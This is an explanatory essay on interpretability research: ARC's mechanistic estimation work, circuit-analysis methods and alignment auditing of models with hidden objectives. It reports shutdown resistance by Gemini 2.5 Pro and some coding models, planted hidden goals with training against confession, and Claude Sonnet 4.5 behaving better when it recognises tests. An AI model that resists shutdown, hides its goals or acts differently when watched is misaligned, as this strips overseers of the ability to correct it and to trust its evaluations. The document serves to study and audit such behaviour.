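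The weak point is that nobody has measured how many bits training used here. ARC finds 40 plausible, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal, and observes that the total cannot exceed the number of bits in the weights, which is 320 if each weight is an ordinary 32-bit number. However, the definition does rule out one kind of cheating, which is to check every region one by one. That works for this network, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so for a much deeper network it would take far more bits than the weights contain.

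For a network with 32 parameters and an input of three numbers, checking everything already takes too much computation. ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in the network, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands the network, which gives the correct answer 98.5% of the time.

The network with 432 parameters takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of its 16 hidden neurons do. One, for example, tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Others track the largest number with some other item excluded, which is useful because the maximum changes only when the largest number is excluded. ARC's researchers used the idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, though it needed 22 hidden neurons.

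ARC considers that understanding incomplete because nobody has turned it into an adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy, though many people would call it good. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that make this kind of analysis difficult, and the approximation errors grow as the neurons become more complicated. ARC has posed an open challenge to estimate the accuracy mechanistically, with no more squared error than sampling that uses the same compute. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the error over many altered copies. ARC would consider a solution a major breakthrough, and full understanding in the sense of surprise accounting would be even harder.

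### Results on random networks

ARC's best results are for untrained networks. By the end of 2025 it had methods for some simpler problems, such as estimating the chance that a random point satisfies a list of random geometric constraints. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, then tackled multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The weights were random, so there was no training to explain and the estimator needed no advice.

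Their method, cumulant propagation, estimates the network's average output without running any inputs through it. It describes each layer's activity with statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are covariances, which measure how pairs of neurons vary together. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the activity departs from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the random inputs and approximates how each layer changes them, ending with the average output. When it tracks cumulants up to order K, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n (the number of neurons per layer) increases.

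Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the basic algorithm matches sampling in the limit of large width. A more compact version beats sampling by a factor of n when the required error is small enough. The proof covers networks whose neurons apply a polynomial function, though the authors expect it to extend to other functions. In experiments with the more common ReLU function at width 256, the compact version beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it fell behind sampling once they tracked cumulants up to order four.

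They also tested rare events by estimating how often a neuron's input would exceed a high threshold. With roughly the computing power needed for 5,695 samples, a sampler is worse than guessing zero once the probability drops below 1 in 5,695. The mechanistic estimate was still within 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower. This goes beyond what the MSP requires and is evidence for ARC's hope that good estimators will also be good at rare events, at least in random networks of this kind.

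The researchers also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate one twice as wide, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees hold for random weights, and weights stop being random as soon as training begins.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Depth was the obvious weakness, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the problem to outsiders. Contestants receive the weights of a random network and estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC predicted that the best algorithms would avoid sampling entirely, but contestants may use any method, including sampling, according to AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC. Their score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget they used, with a minimum multiplier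 of one half, and the lowest score wins.

The networks in Phase 1, which ended in August 2026, were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. In *A technique census of Phase 1*, the contestant jamesrahenry sorted the public write-ups by method, with help from a language model, and found that improved forms of sampling beat methods like ARC's. One contestant found that an estimator that tracked only means and covariances had about 40 times the error of plain sampling. Another found that the advantage of ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at a depth of 4 to 1.3-fold at 32, where the method was also unstable. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports that the team put most of its effort into the analytic approach because it had misread a table of results, and did better after it switched to sampling.

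That looks bad for ARC's prediction, but the leading contestants have not explained their methods. Their squared errors were a few billionths, about a hundred times smaller than the best in any write-up. They may have a method that nobody else has thought of, or they may have partly matched the sampling error in the averages that the organisers use as the right answers. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the organisers are re-running the Phase 1 entries privately, and no official results have appeared as of early October 2026.

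Phase 2 closes on 17 October. Its networks are 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, which should suit ARC's methods better. One entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), weights covariance propagation at three quarters and sampling at one quarter, and reports a 25% improvement on the baseline.

Some of the Phase 1 entries also show why "mechanistic" needs a definition. Two teams ran each network on inputs from 66,048 directions, which they took from a mathematical design instead of drawing them at random. This method passes ARC's rough test for being mechanistic, which is whether a method avoids random sampling. But it seems to break ARC's rule against assuming that unexamined inputs behave like examined ones. One could reply that the method is still deductive, because the design gives exact averages for simple enough functions. If a method like this won, people could disagree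 about whether ARC's prediction was right.

A win for sampling would not refute the MSP, which is the claim that a good estimator exists. Such an estimator could still exist no matter how many contestants failed.

### From an estimate to an aligned system

The MSP is one part of a longer plan. ARC hopes that developers will monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it, then turn that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator. They would use the estimator to calculate the probability of catastrophe and train the model to reduce that probability. Besides the estimator, this requires a way to find and encode structure, a way to handle real-world inputs, and something to align the model to.

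ARC acknowledges that little of this exists. On encoding structure, it does not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and it says that continued failure would be a huge red flag. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. A network's weights could in principle be just as opaque, but someone who had followed the training might still know what went into them. This is ARC's reason for watching the training as well as inspecting the finished model.

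The ban on generalising from samples needs an exception for real-world inputs. For example, nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, so it has to be measured. ARC argues that this is safe because nature, unlike a trained model, has not been optimised to look good to us. ARC has recently spent very little time on what to align the model to. It leans towards deferring to what users would conclude later, without letting the model manipulate them into that conclusion.

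Even an estimator that perfectly calculates how often the catastrophe detector will go off is useless if the model can fool the detector. To address this, ARC proposes *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Developers would first make the detector robust enough that only deliberate deception could get past it. They would then explain why the detector normally stays silent, flag any input on which it stays silent for an unusual reason, and train the model to avoid both alarms and flags. In the SmartVault, the owner would get a warning when the video looked fine because of a picture in front of the camera rather than because the diamond was there.

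The idea still lacks a mathematical statement. ARC has mostly put it aside while it works on explaining why models perform well at all, and its essay lists anomaly detection as optional. That is hard to accept in a plan that relies on a detector the model might evade, unless something else addresses this weakness.

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, describes two bets in *returning to arc*. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour by training. "Train and explain" depends on this second bet, to which he gives less than even odds.

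Christiano's conditions for success also go well beyond the MSP. ARC must find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, and its methods must work on models trained on real-world data. The resulting estimates must reach the quality ARC is aiming for, including on questions that sampling cannot answer in practice. He gives these goals, not the inequality, a chance of about 10%.

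## Mechanistic interpretability as full reverse engineering

Ambitious mechanistic interpretability aims for explanations that people can read, whereas ARC would accept one that only an algorithm can read. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, describes the goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) as fully understanding how neural networks work. He admits that nobody has a watertight definition of "full understanding". In practice, researchers judge explanations with tests, but a wrong explanation can pass any single test.

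### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a pattern in a network's activations that corresponds to a concept, such as "a dog's head" or "text inside quotation marks". A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce some behaviour. For example, detectors for snouts, fur and eyes may feed a detector for dogs' heads. If every neuron stood for one feature, people could read a network neuron by neuron.

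Neurons in a language model mostly can't be interpreted individually, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that networks use superposition, which means that they store more features than they have neurons. Suppose a network has to fit three features into two neurons. If the two activations are the axes of a graph, each feature can be an arrow, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. When one feature is fully on, the reading is 1 along its own arrow and −0.5 along the other two, so a rule that ignores negative readings gets the right answer. When two features are on together, each reads only 0.5. This arrangement works well if the features rarely occur together, but neither neuron stands for a single feature.

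*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes what Olah's team at Anthropic hoped to do once it had solved superposition. Safety calls for claims about everything a model might do, such as "a model will never lie", whereas machine learning usually deals in averages. With a complete set of features, researchers might be able to check such a claim by going through the features one by one. Olah calls this a "north star", but also a vague, highly speculative idea with a significant chance of not working.

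Olah starts from small parts of a network because it is easy to find false support for a theory about the whole. A researcher who expects an image model to contain a dog-head detector can train a probe that appears to find one in a layer where the network has so far computed only snouts, fur and eyes. The probe works because those features together predict a dog's head very well. Statements about a small enough circuit are closer to mathematics, and people can check them. Olah compares these statements to axioms, which mathematicians rarely use directly but can fall back on.

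Gao's reasons are more practical. He likens testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Mechanistic understanding, in his comparison, is like using a debugger, which exposes wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. He also expects future systems to differ greatly from present ones, and developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

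### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made the best-known early attempt to explain a complete behaviour in a real language model. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model prefers the right name, here Mary, to the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

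The researchers attributed this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which move information between word positions. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others pass this information to the "name movers", which then skip "John" and copy the remaining name to the output.

They tested the circuit, C, by comparing it with the whole model, M. They measured F, the average gap between the scores for the right name and the wrong one. To run C alone, they froze every attention head outside C at its average value on similar sentences with three unrelated names. K is any set of parts that they removed from C.

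| Criterion | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | F(C) is close to F(M) | The two differ by 0.46, where F(M) is 3.56 |
| Completeness | For every K, C without K performs like M without K | Small differences for random K and for whole classes of heads; up to 3.09 when a search looked for the worst K |
| Minimality | For every part, there is some K such that removing the part as well as K makes a large difference | At least 1% of F(M) for every part |

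Passing the faithfulness test shows that the circuit can reproduce most of the model's performance, in this case 87%, but the model may still do the task some other way. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer. An explanation that mentions only one is perfectly faithful but leaves out half of the mechanism. Something similar happened in GPT-2 when the researchers knocked out all the name movers. Performance fell by only 5%, because backup heads that normally do something else took over. F is also an average, so a circuit that is more confident than the model on half the sentences and less confident on the other half could match the model's score without matching its output on any sentence.

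The completeness test is meant to catch missing backups. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, even before counting the word positions at which each head acts, so nobody can test them all. The circuit looked complete until the researchers searched for subsets that would make it fail the test. They also tried a cruder circuit that left out the backup heads and some others. It differed from the full model by only 0.1, so on faithfulness alone it was at least as good as the circuit they preferred. Random knockouts showed that it was less complete, though the targeted search found similarly bad failures in both circuits.

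A circuit that passes the minimality test has no unnecessary heads, but the explanation of what each head does can still be wrong. All three criteria test only which heads belong to the circuit, so mixing up the heads' labels would not change the scores. Wang and colleagues tested the labels separately. For example, the name movers copied the name they were attending to more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also used their explanation to predict a weakness. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. On such sentences, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

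The explanation covers only attention heads. The model also has MLP layers, and it cannot do the task if all of them after the first are knocked out. Those layers stay active in the circuit, but their role is unexplained.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests explanations of what a network's parts do, as well as claims about which parts matter. Any explanation of how a network works implies that some activations are interchangeable. For example, if a certain attention head encodes only the position of the repeated name, its output for the sentence about Mary and John should work just as well in a sentence about Alice and Tom at the beach, provided the repeated name is in the same place. Researchers make every swap that the hypothesis permits, and replace activations it treats as irrelevant with their values on other inputs. The hypothesis passes if the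 model performs as well as before.

Passing shows that, on the inputs tested, the model ignores the distinctions it should ignore if the hypothesis is true. This test is harder to pass than Wang's knockouts, which fix each component at an average. An average name carries hardly any information, but a name from another sentence is misleading and will worsen the model's performance if the model uses it at all.

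However, a vague hypothesis can get a perfect score without explaining anything. If a researcher claims only that the output depends on the entire input, no swaps are allowed, so the model behaves exactly as before. Researchers therefore have to consider how specific a hypothesis is as well as its score. The score is usually a single percentage, and *interpretability science*, a researcher's personal page, warns that errors can cancel out within it. Causal scrubbing also provides little evidence about inputs that nobody tried. If a model misbehaves only after one rare phrase, a hypothesis that omits the misbehaviour can pass a test on a million ordinary sentences.

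### Replacing activations with simulated ones

Gao would use causal scrubbing, or some successor to it, to test explanations of circuits. For features, he proposes that a researcher write down when a feature activates, and that someone who has only that description predict its activation on new text. The tester then replaces the real activations in the network with the predicted ones and checks whether the network performs worse.

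If it doesn't, the description captures what the rest of the network uses the feature for on that text, though it may still name the wrong concept. "Fires on dogs' heads" might predict a fur detector's activity well on photographs of dogs but fail on a fur coat. Rare features make the test even easier to pass. If a feature appears once in a million words, the description "never active" will score almost perfectly, although a feature for some dangerous behaviour might well be that rare. Even a perfect description of when a feature is active doesn't explain how the network computes it, so this test should be paired with a circuit test.

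A feature can be weakly or strongly active, so a description that gives only "on" or "off" may lose information the network uses. In one OpenAI model, a single component has three levels of activation, depending on whether the text is outside a list, inside a list, or inside a nested list.

### OpenAI's sparse circuits

That component comes from Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, who tried to build networks that would be easier to explain. An ordinary language model is dense, which means it uses nearly all its weights. They trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. With so few connections, a network is less able to spread a concept over many neurons.

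They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when everything else was frozen at its average value over the whole training data. This is a stricter knockout than Wang's, which used averages over sentences very similar to the test sentences. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit ruined performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

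The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron to find where the string began and copies the value of the second, which determines which mark the model uses to close the string.

Researchers used their explanation of a circuit for closing brackets to predict when the model would fail. The model measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text, so they expected a very long list to dilute the signal. It did, and the model closed nested lists with too few brackets. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. The successful prediction is better evidence for the explanation than a high score on the original task, because the explanation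 had to be right about inputs that weren't used to develop it.

This is still far from a fully understood network. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each. The components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The components of the bracket circuit have 283, and parts that the researchers left out of their account have another 1,217. The explanation doesn't cover what the other connections do.

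A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), looked at single weights instead of circuits chosen for a task. It found that people could explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights, which was not true of the dense models. This suggests that the readable circuits were not just lucky choices, though the whole network has not been explained.

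The alignment tax is large, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They hope to use them as model organisms, perhaps up to the level of GPT-3, and to look for the same patterns in dense models. They also trained "bridges" that translate between a sparse model and a dense one. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to use the other kind of quotation mark. A second, similar experiment had a weaker effect, and they call both preliminary.

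### A score of zero

Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. Values that should have been interchangeable were interchangeable on only some tasks. The circuits also performed much worse when they replaced irrelevant components with random values from the training data instead of averages.

In his essay, Gao goes further and writes that the strongest metrics he and his colleagues can devise give "a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques". He doesn't say which metrics these are. If success means passing them, no technique has succeeded even slightly, and researchers can't use the scores to choose between techniques. They have to use weaker metrics, on which a good result is not yet success. Gao also sees an incentive problem, because a team that meets a stricter standard may find a circuit that looks no more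 impressive than the last one. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

One commenter on the essay objected that the goal was unclear and considered three versions of it. In the most demanding version, a single person understands the system well enough to answer any question about it without passing the question to another machine. The commenter thinks this is unattainable because the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no person can know all of it.

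The commenter thinks a weaker standard also fails. Under this standard, the person need only be able to answer any given question after enough study, looking up the relevant details as needed. But to be certain of an answer, they must show that nothing elsewhere in the network would overturn it, which requires all the detail they had hoped to leave out. The claims Olah hopes for, such as "a model will never lie", face the same difficulty, since an exception could be anywhere.

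In the last version, the person's answer would rest on good but fallible arguments, and would only have to be more reliable than answers from cruder methods. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this version, but components like GPT-2's backup heads, and others that work against the right answer, make such arguments difficult in practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that redundant pathways often make it hard to show that a circuit is strictly necessary and sufficient. A goal this modest is also hard to distinguish from the pragmatic approach that Google DeepMind's team has chosen in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The commenter still wants people to pursue most of the ambitious agendas, and objects mainly to praising a result that is probably impossible.

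Olah partly answers the worry about detail. Features often come in families, such as detectors for the same shape at different angles, and people can understand a large, well-organised database without memorising every entry. This helps with the most demanding version of the goal, but it helps less with the version in which a person has to rule out exceptions, because an exception by definition falls outside the pattern.

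AI systems could read the reverse-engineered network for people, who would then have to trust those systems. Olah compares this to the four-colour theorem, which computers proved in a way no human can follow, and adds the more serious worry that an AI auditor might not be trustworthy. ARC's surprise accounting does not require a human reader.

Gao's essay defends working without a precise goal, though he wrote it before the objection was made. It argues that artificial general intelligence is also hard to define, yet research towards it has advanced very quickly using imperfect benchmarks. Gao expects interpretability researchers to keep finding flaws in their metrics and replacing them with stronger ones, until perhaps they have a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT language models.

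This is a good defence of doing the research, but it doesn't supply a success condition, because progress from one metric to the next shows that explanations are improving without showing how far they have to go. The comparison with AI capabilities is also a little generous. When a benchmark is misleading, customers soon notice that the model can't do their work, whereas a wrong explanation of a network may go unnoticed for years. Predictions like the one about long lists are the closest thing interpretability has to that customer feedback. Another commenter, who supports the ambitious approach, at least implied a deadline by saying that a promising agenda was one that could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

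### More than one explanation

Phrases such as "the algorithm the network has learned" imply that there is only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough for a computer to check every possible explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in many ways. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

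Researchers can find a circuit and then interpret it, or start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried both. With the first approach, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. These had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. With the second, they tested two candidate algorithms by changing intermediate values in the algorithm, making the corresponding changes in the network and checking whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 different ways in total to place them in it.

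Larger networks were more ambiguous. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, presumably because it left less spare capacity. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them down to one either.

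These are toy networks, and many of the 85 circuits might fail Wang's completeness test, since Méloux and colleagues tested only whether each circuit worked by itself. A language model uses its neurons for far more tasks, which may leave less room for rival explanations, but it also has vastly more components. Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why.

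Researchers can't list every explanation of a language model, but they can check whether an explanation still holds after a small change in the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) retested Wang's sentences in GPT-2 using an automatic method for finding circuits, limited to 5% of the model's connections. A circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. A circuit found on sentences with filler text scored 0.18 on those sentences and 0.33 on sentences without it. Because the second circuit did better on sentences it wasn't found on, the score must depend a good deal on the choice of sentences. Results like these make it reasonable to ask, as a mathematician commenting on Gao's essay did, whether there might be a good explanation for each region of the data but none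 for all of it.

One response is to require an explanation to account for every state of the network. Méloux and colleagues suggest doing this by drawing on causal abstraction, a mathematical theory of when a simple model correctly summarises a complicated one. Geiger (2025) used the theory to describe causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and several other methods in one formal language that allows for degrees of faithfulness. But *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that causal abstraction is strictly a yes-or-no relation, whereas real interpretations fit more or less well, or cover only part of what a model does. A position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), makes the more modest demand that researchers state the assumptions they rely on to identify causal claims.

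The other response is to accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network, even if it isn't unique. This is harmless for XOR, since every valid algorithm gives the same answers, but it could be a serious problem in the cases Olah cares about. Suppose two explanations of a chatbot's honest answers pass every test, but only one includes a step that checks whether anybody is watching. Both fit all the conversations the researchers have examined, but they lead to different predictions about what the chatbot will do when nobody is watching.

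## Mechanistic interpretability as auditing

By a more modest standard, interpretability research succeeds if its tools help people find or fix problems in real models, even if most of the network remains unexplained. The usual setting is an alignment audit, in which somebody examines a model for hidden goals or unwanted behavior without knowing what, if anything, is wrong with it.

### DeepMind's pragmatic approach

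In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. The team had been disappointed by the progress, and most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now matters, such as long chains of reasoning in large models. The team still regards reverse engineering as one of several approaches that might work, but wants people to judge it by its results on useful tasks, like any other method.

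Each of the team's projects should have a "North Star", a stepping-stone goal on the way to safe advanced AI. This goal is much nearer than the one Olah called a North Star. One example is stopping models from acting differently when they recognise a test. As a proxy task, researchers might try to suppress that behaviour in a current model that shows it. They start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop more elaborate ones only if those fail.

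The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would change a researcher's mind about progress towards the North Star. Suppose a lie detector catches only models that write "I should lie now" in their reasoning. It could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss every strategic lie, so the score shouldn't change a researcher's view of progress.

This test is useful because researchers can apply it before they do any work. But it depends on one person's beliefs, so a result that convinces the team might not convince a sceptic. DeepMind also allows researchers to explore first and then choose a task to validate what they found, which gives them more chances to find one they can pass. DeepMind's main safeguard is a time limit, ideally two weeks, after which researchers who cannot find a suitable task should usually move on.

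One of the team's own projects shows a different difficulty. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that also held a script for shutting it down. It sometimes disabled the script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. However, another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted.

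This was a success by the pragmatic standard, but nobody had looked inside the network. DeepMind's team says its broader programme isn't really mechanistic interpretability, and that the label doesn't matter. That is fair if the aim is to make AI safe, but the label matters to anyone forecasting whether interpretability will succeed, because they need to know whether a problem solved by careful prompting counts as a success for interpretability.

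### The hidden-objective game

The best-known auditing exercise comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model the hidden goal of doing whatever reward models rate highly. A reward model is a separate network that scores a language model's answers during training, so the exercise imitates the case where a model seeks high scores instead of serving its user.

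In a later essay, *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks describes how the researchers planted the goal. Over several phases of training, they showed the model many documents that more or less stated it. Some of the model's bad behaviour then followed from the goal without being directly trained. The model could state the goal but normally did not. Building the model took 8 to 12 person-months, though Marks thinks a similar one would now take 1.5 to 3.

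*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. This was the red-team exercise that Amodei describes in his essay, in which interpretability tools helped some of the teams. Google DeepMind's reservation is that the teams received a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for those documents. Such a search would not help a developer whose model picks up a bad goal by accident, because no document would describe the goal.

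The result also doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed, since the teams could combine them with other methods. The researchers couldn't repeat the game with the same people, who now knew the answer, so a group at Anthropic replaced the human auditors with AI agents. They could run an agent many times with and without a tool and measure the difference.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* extends this method to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour by training models either on example conversations or on documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, so there are four models for each behaviour.

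The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were black-box, meaning that they used only the model's inputs and outputs:

- Having the model continue raw text, outside the chat format, raised success to 58.0%.
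- Having it write the user's next message raised success to 53.2%.
- Writing the start of its reply raised success to 51.6%.

These figures are for versions in which a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts. Without that help, the agent did no better using the same three techniques than with chat alone.

White-box tools, which read or change a model's activations, helped on only one kind of model:

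| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average success with white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 46.9%, against 40.2% |
| Conversations | Weaker | About 34% either way |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 percentage points lower |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 percentage points lower |

One white-box tool, which steered the model's activations towards honesty, reduced the agent's success rate to 22.3%. The steered model often claimed to be misaligned in ways it wasn't, and the agent followed up these false confessions.

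Some improvements were much larger than the average. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this bias in one of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. A sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features, pointed the agent to features about regulation and raised that to eight. A tool that describes activations in ordinary language raised it to 14, but two of the black-box tools reached 15.

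A tool can also find the right evidence without helping the audit, if the agent doesn't follow it up. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to waste less of this evidence, so interpretability tools might help a stronger auditor more.

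So interpretability tools sometimes beat plain conversation but did not beat the best black-box methods. Cywiński's team found much the same when it tried to extract secrets from models. But in a 2025 auditing game, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. AuditBench's scoring is also generous. An agent that makes one correct guess and nine wrong ones gets full marks, but the auditor of a real model would still have to work out which of the ten was right.

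### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that a scenario is a test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. In Google DeepMind's account, the model had become much better at spotting tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness by steering (adding or subtracting a pattern of activations while the model runs), the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, uses this case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as a good example of useful interpretability, and likes that the method was so simple.

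Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* contains both figures. The 0% comes from 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Steering against each of 14 patterns that seemed related to fiction, simulation or testing made the model mention tests less often. The highest rate of misaligned actions was 8–9%, but most patterns produced between 1% and 5% or none. Steering against ten random features produced no misaligned actions, so the increase was not just the effect of disturbing the model.

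The 8% is therefore the largest effect in a series of attempts, and not an estimate of how the model behaves when it believes a situation is real. The sample was also small. Eight bad actions in 100 would be compatible with an underlying rate of anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Two other tests gave weaker results:

| Test | How often Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed | Older model, Sonnet 4 |
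|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | No figure given |

Even with its awareness of being tested suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than its predecessor wherever Anthropic gives a comparison. Anthropic does not know how this awareness affected the model's behaviour, and says that strategic deception isn't needed to explain the effect. Recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. The patterns might also have partly represented ethics as well as testing, so that suppressing them directly made the model less ethical. Anthropic and DeepMind both think this second explanation is unlikely, but Anthropic cannot rule it out.

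How the researchers chose the steering strength adds some doubt. DeepMind warns that researchers should adjust steering to suppress awareness, and never to raise the rate of misalignment, which is what they are trying to measure. The system card says the researchers adjusted the strength by hand to maximise "observable effects", but doesn't specify which effects.

The model repeatedly mentioned being tested, so the problem with the tests was visible without interpretability. Steering added evidence that this awareness changed the model's behavior. In one scenario, the model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test, but it deleted them when the researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. This was a success for the tools because it gave Anthropic a reason to trust its own test scores less.

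DeepMind concludes that partial understanding was enough. With it, researchers could tell that the scores were too favourable, but not what they should have been. To work out the correct scores, they would need to know what the patterns represent and whether steering made the model behave as it would in ordinary use. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a similar project Hua worked on, which used models deliberately trained to act differently in evaluations. With such models, researchers can check whether steering brings out the behaviour they trained into the model.

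Evaluation awareness remained a problem. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Anthropic found that the later Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did, though so far with only modest effects on its behaviour.

### Amodei's target for 2027

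Anthropic's goal, in Amodei's words, is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. It would be difficult to agree on whether this goal had been met, even though it sounds precise.

"Reliably" could refer to how often a tool finds real flaws or how often its warnings are right. The steering tool that produced false confessions would do badly on the second measure even if it found every real flaw. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that finding deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" would already be very helpful. Wiblin's introduction offers one of the few figures available, saying that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people muddle through. But that figure is a standard for reading concepts, and a tool could meet it and still miss the few concepts that matter.

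Whether an audit has found "most" problems can only be judged if the total is known. AuditBench has 14 behaviours, so most means at least eight. But nobody knows how many problems a real model has, and a simple count would give harmless flattery the same weight as a plan to seize power. "Problems" is just as vague, since elsewhere in his essay Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would find a wide range of issues, from lying to weaknesses that let users get round a model's safeguards.

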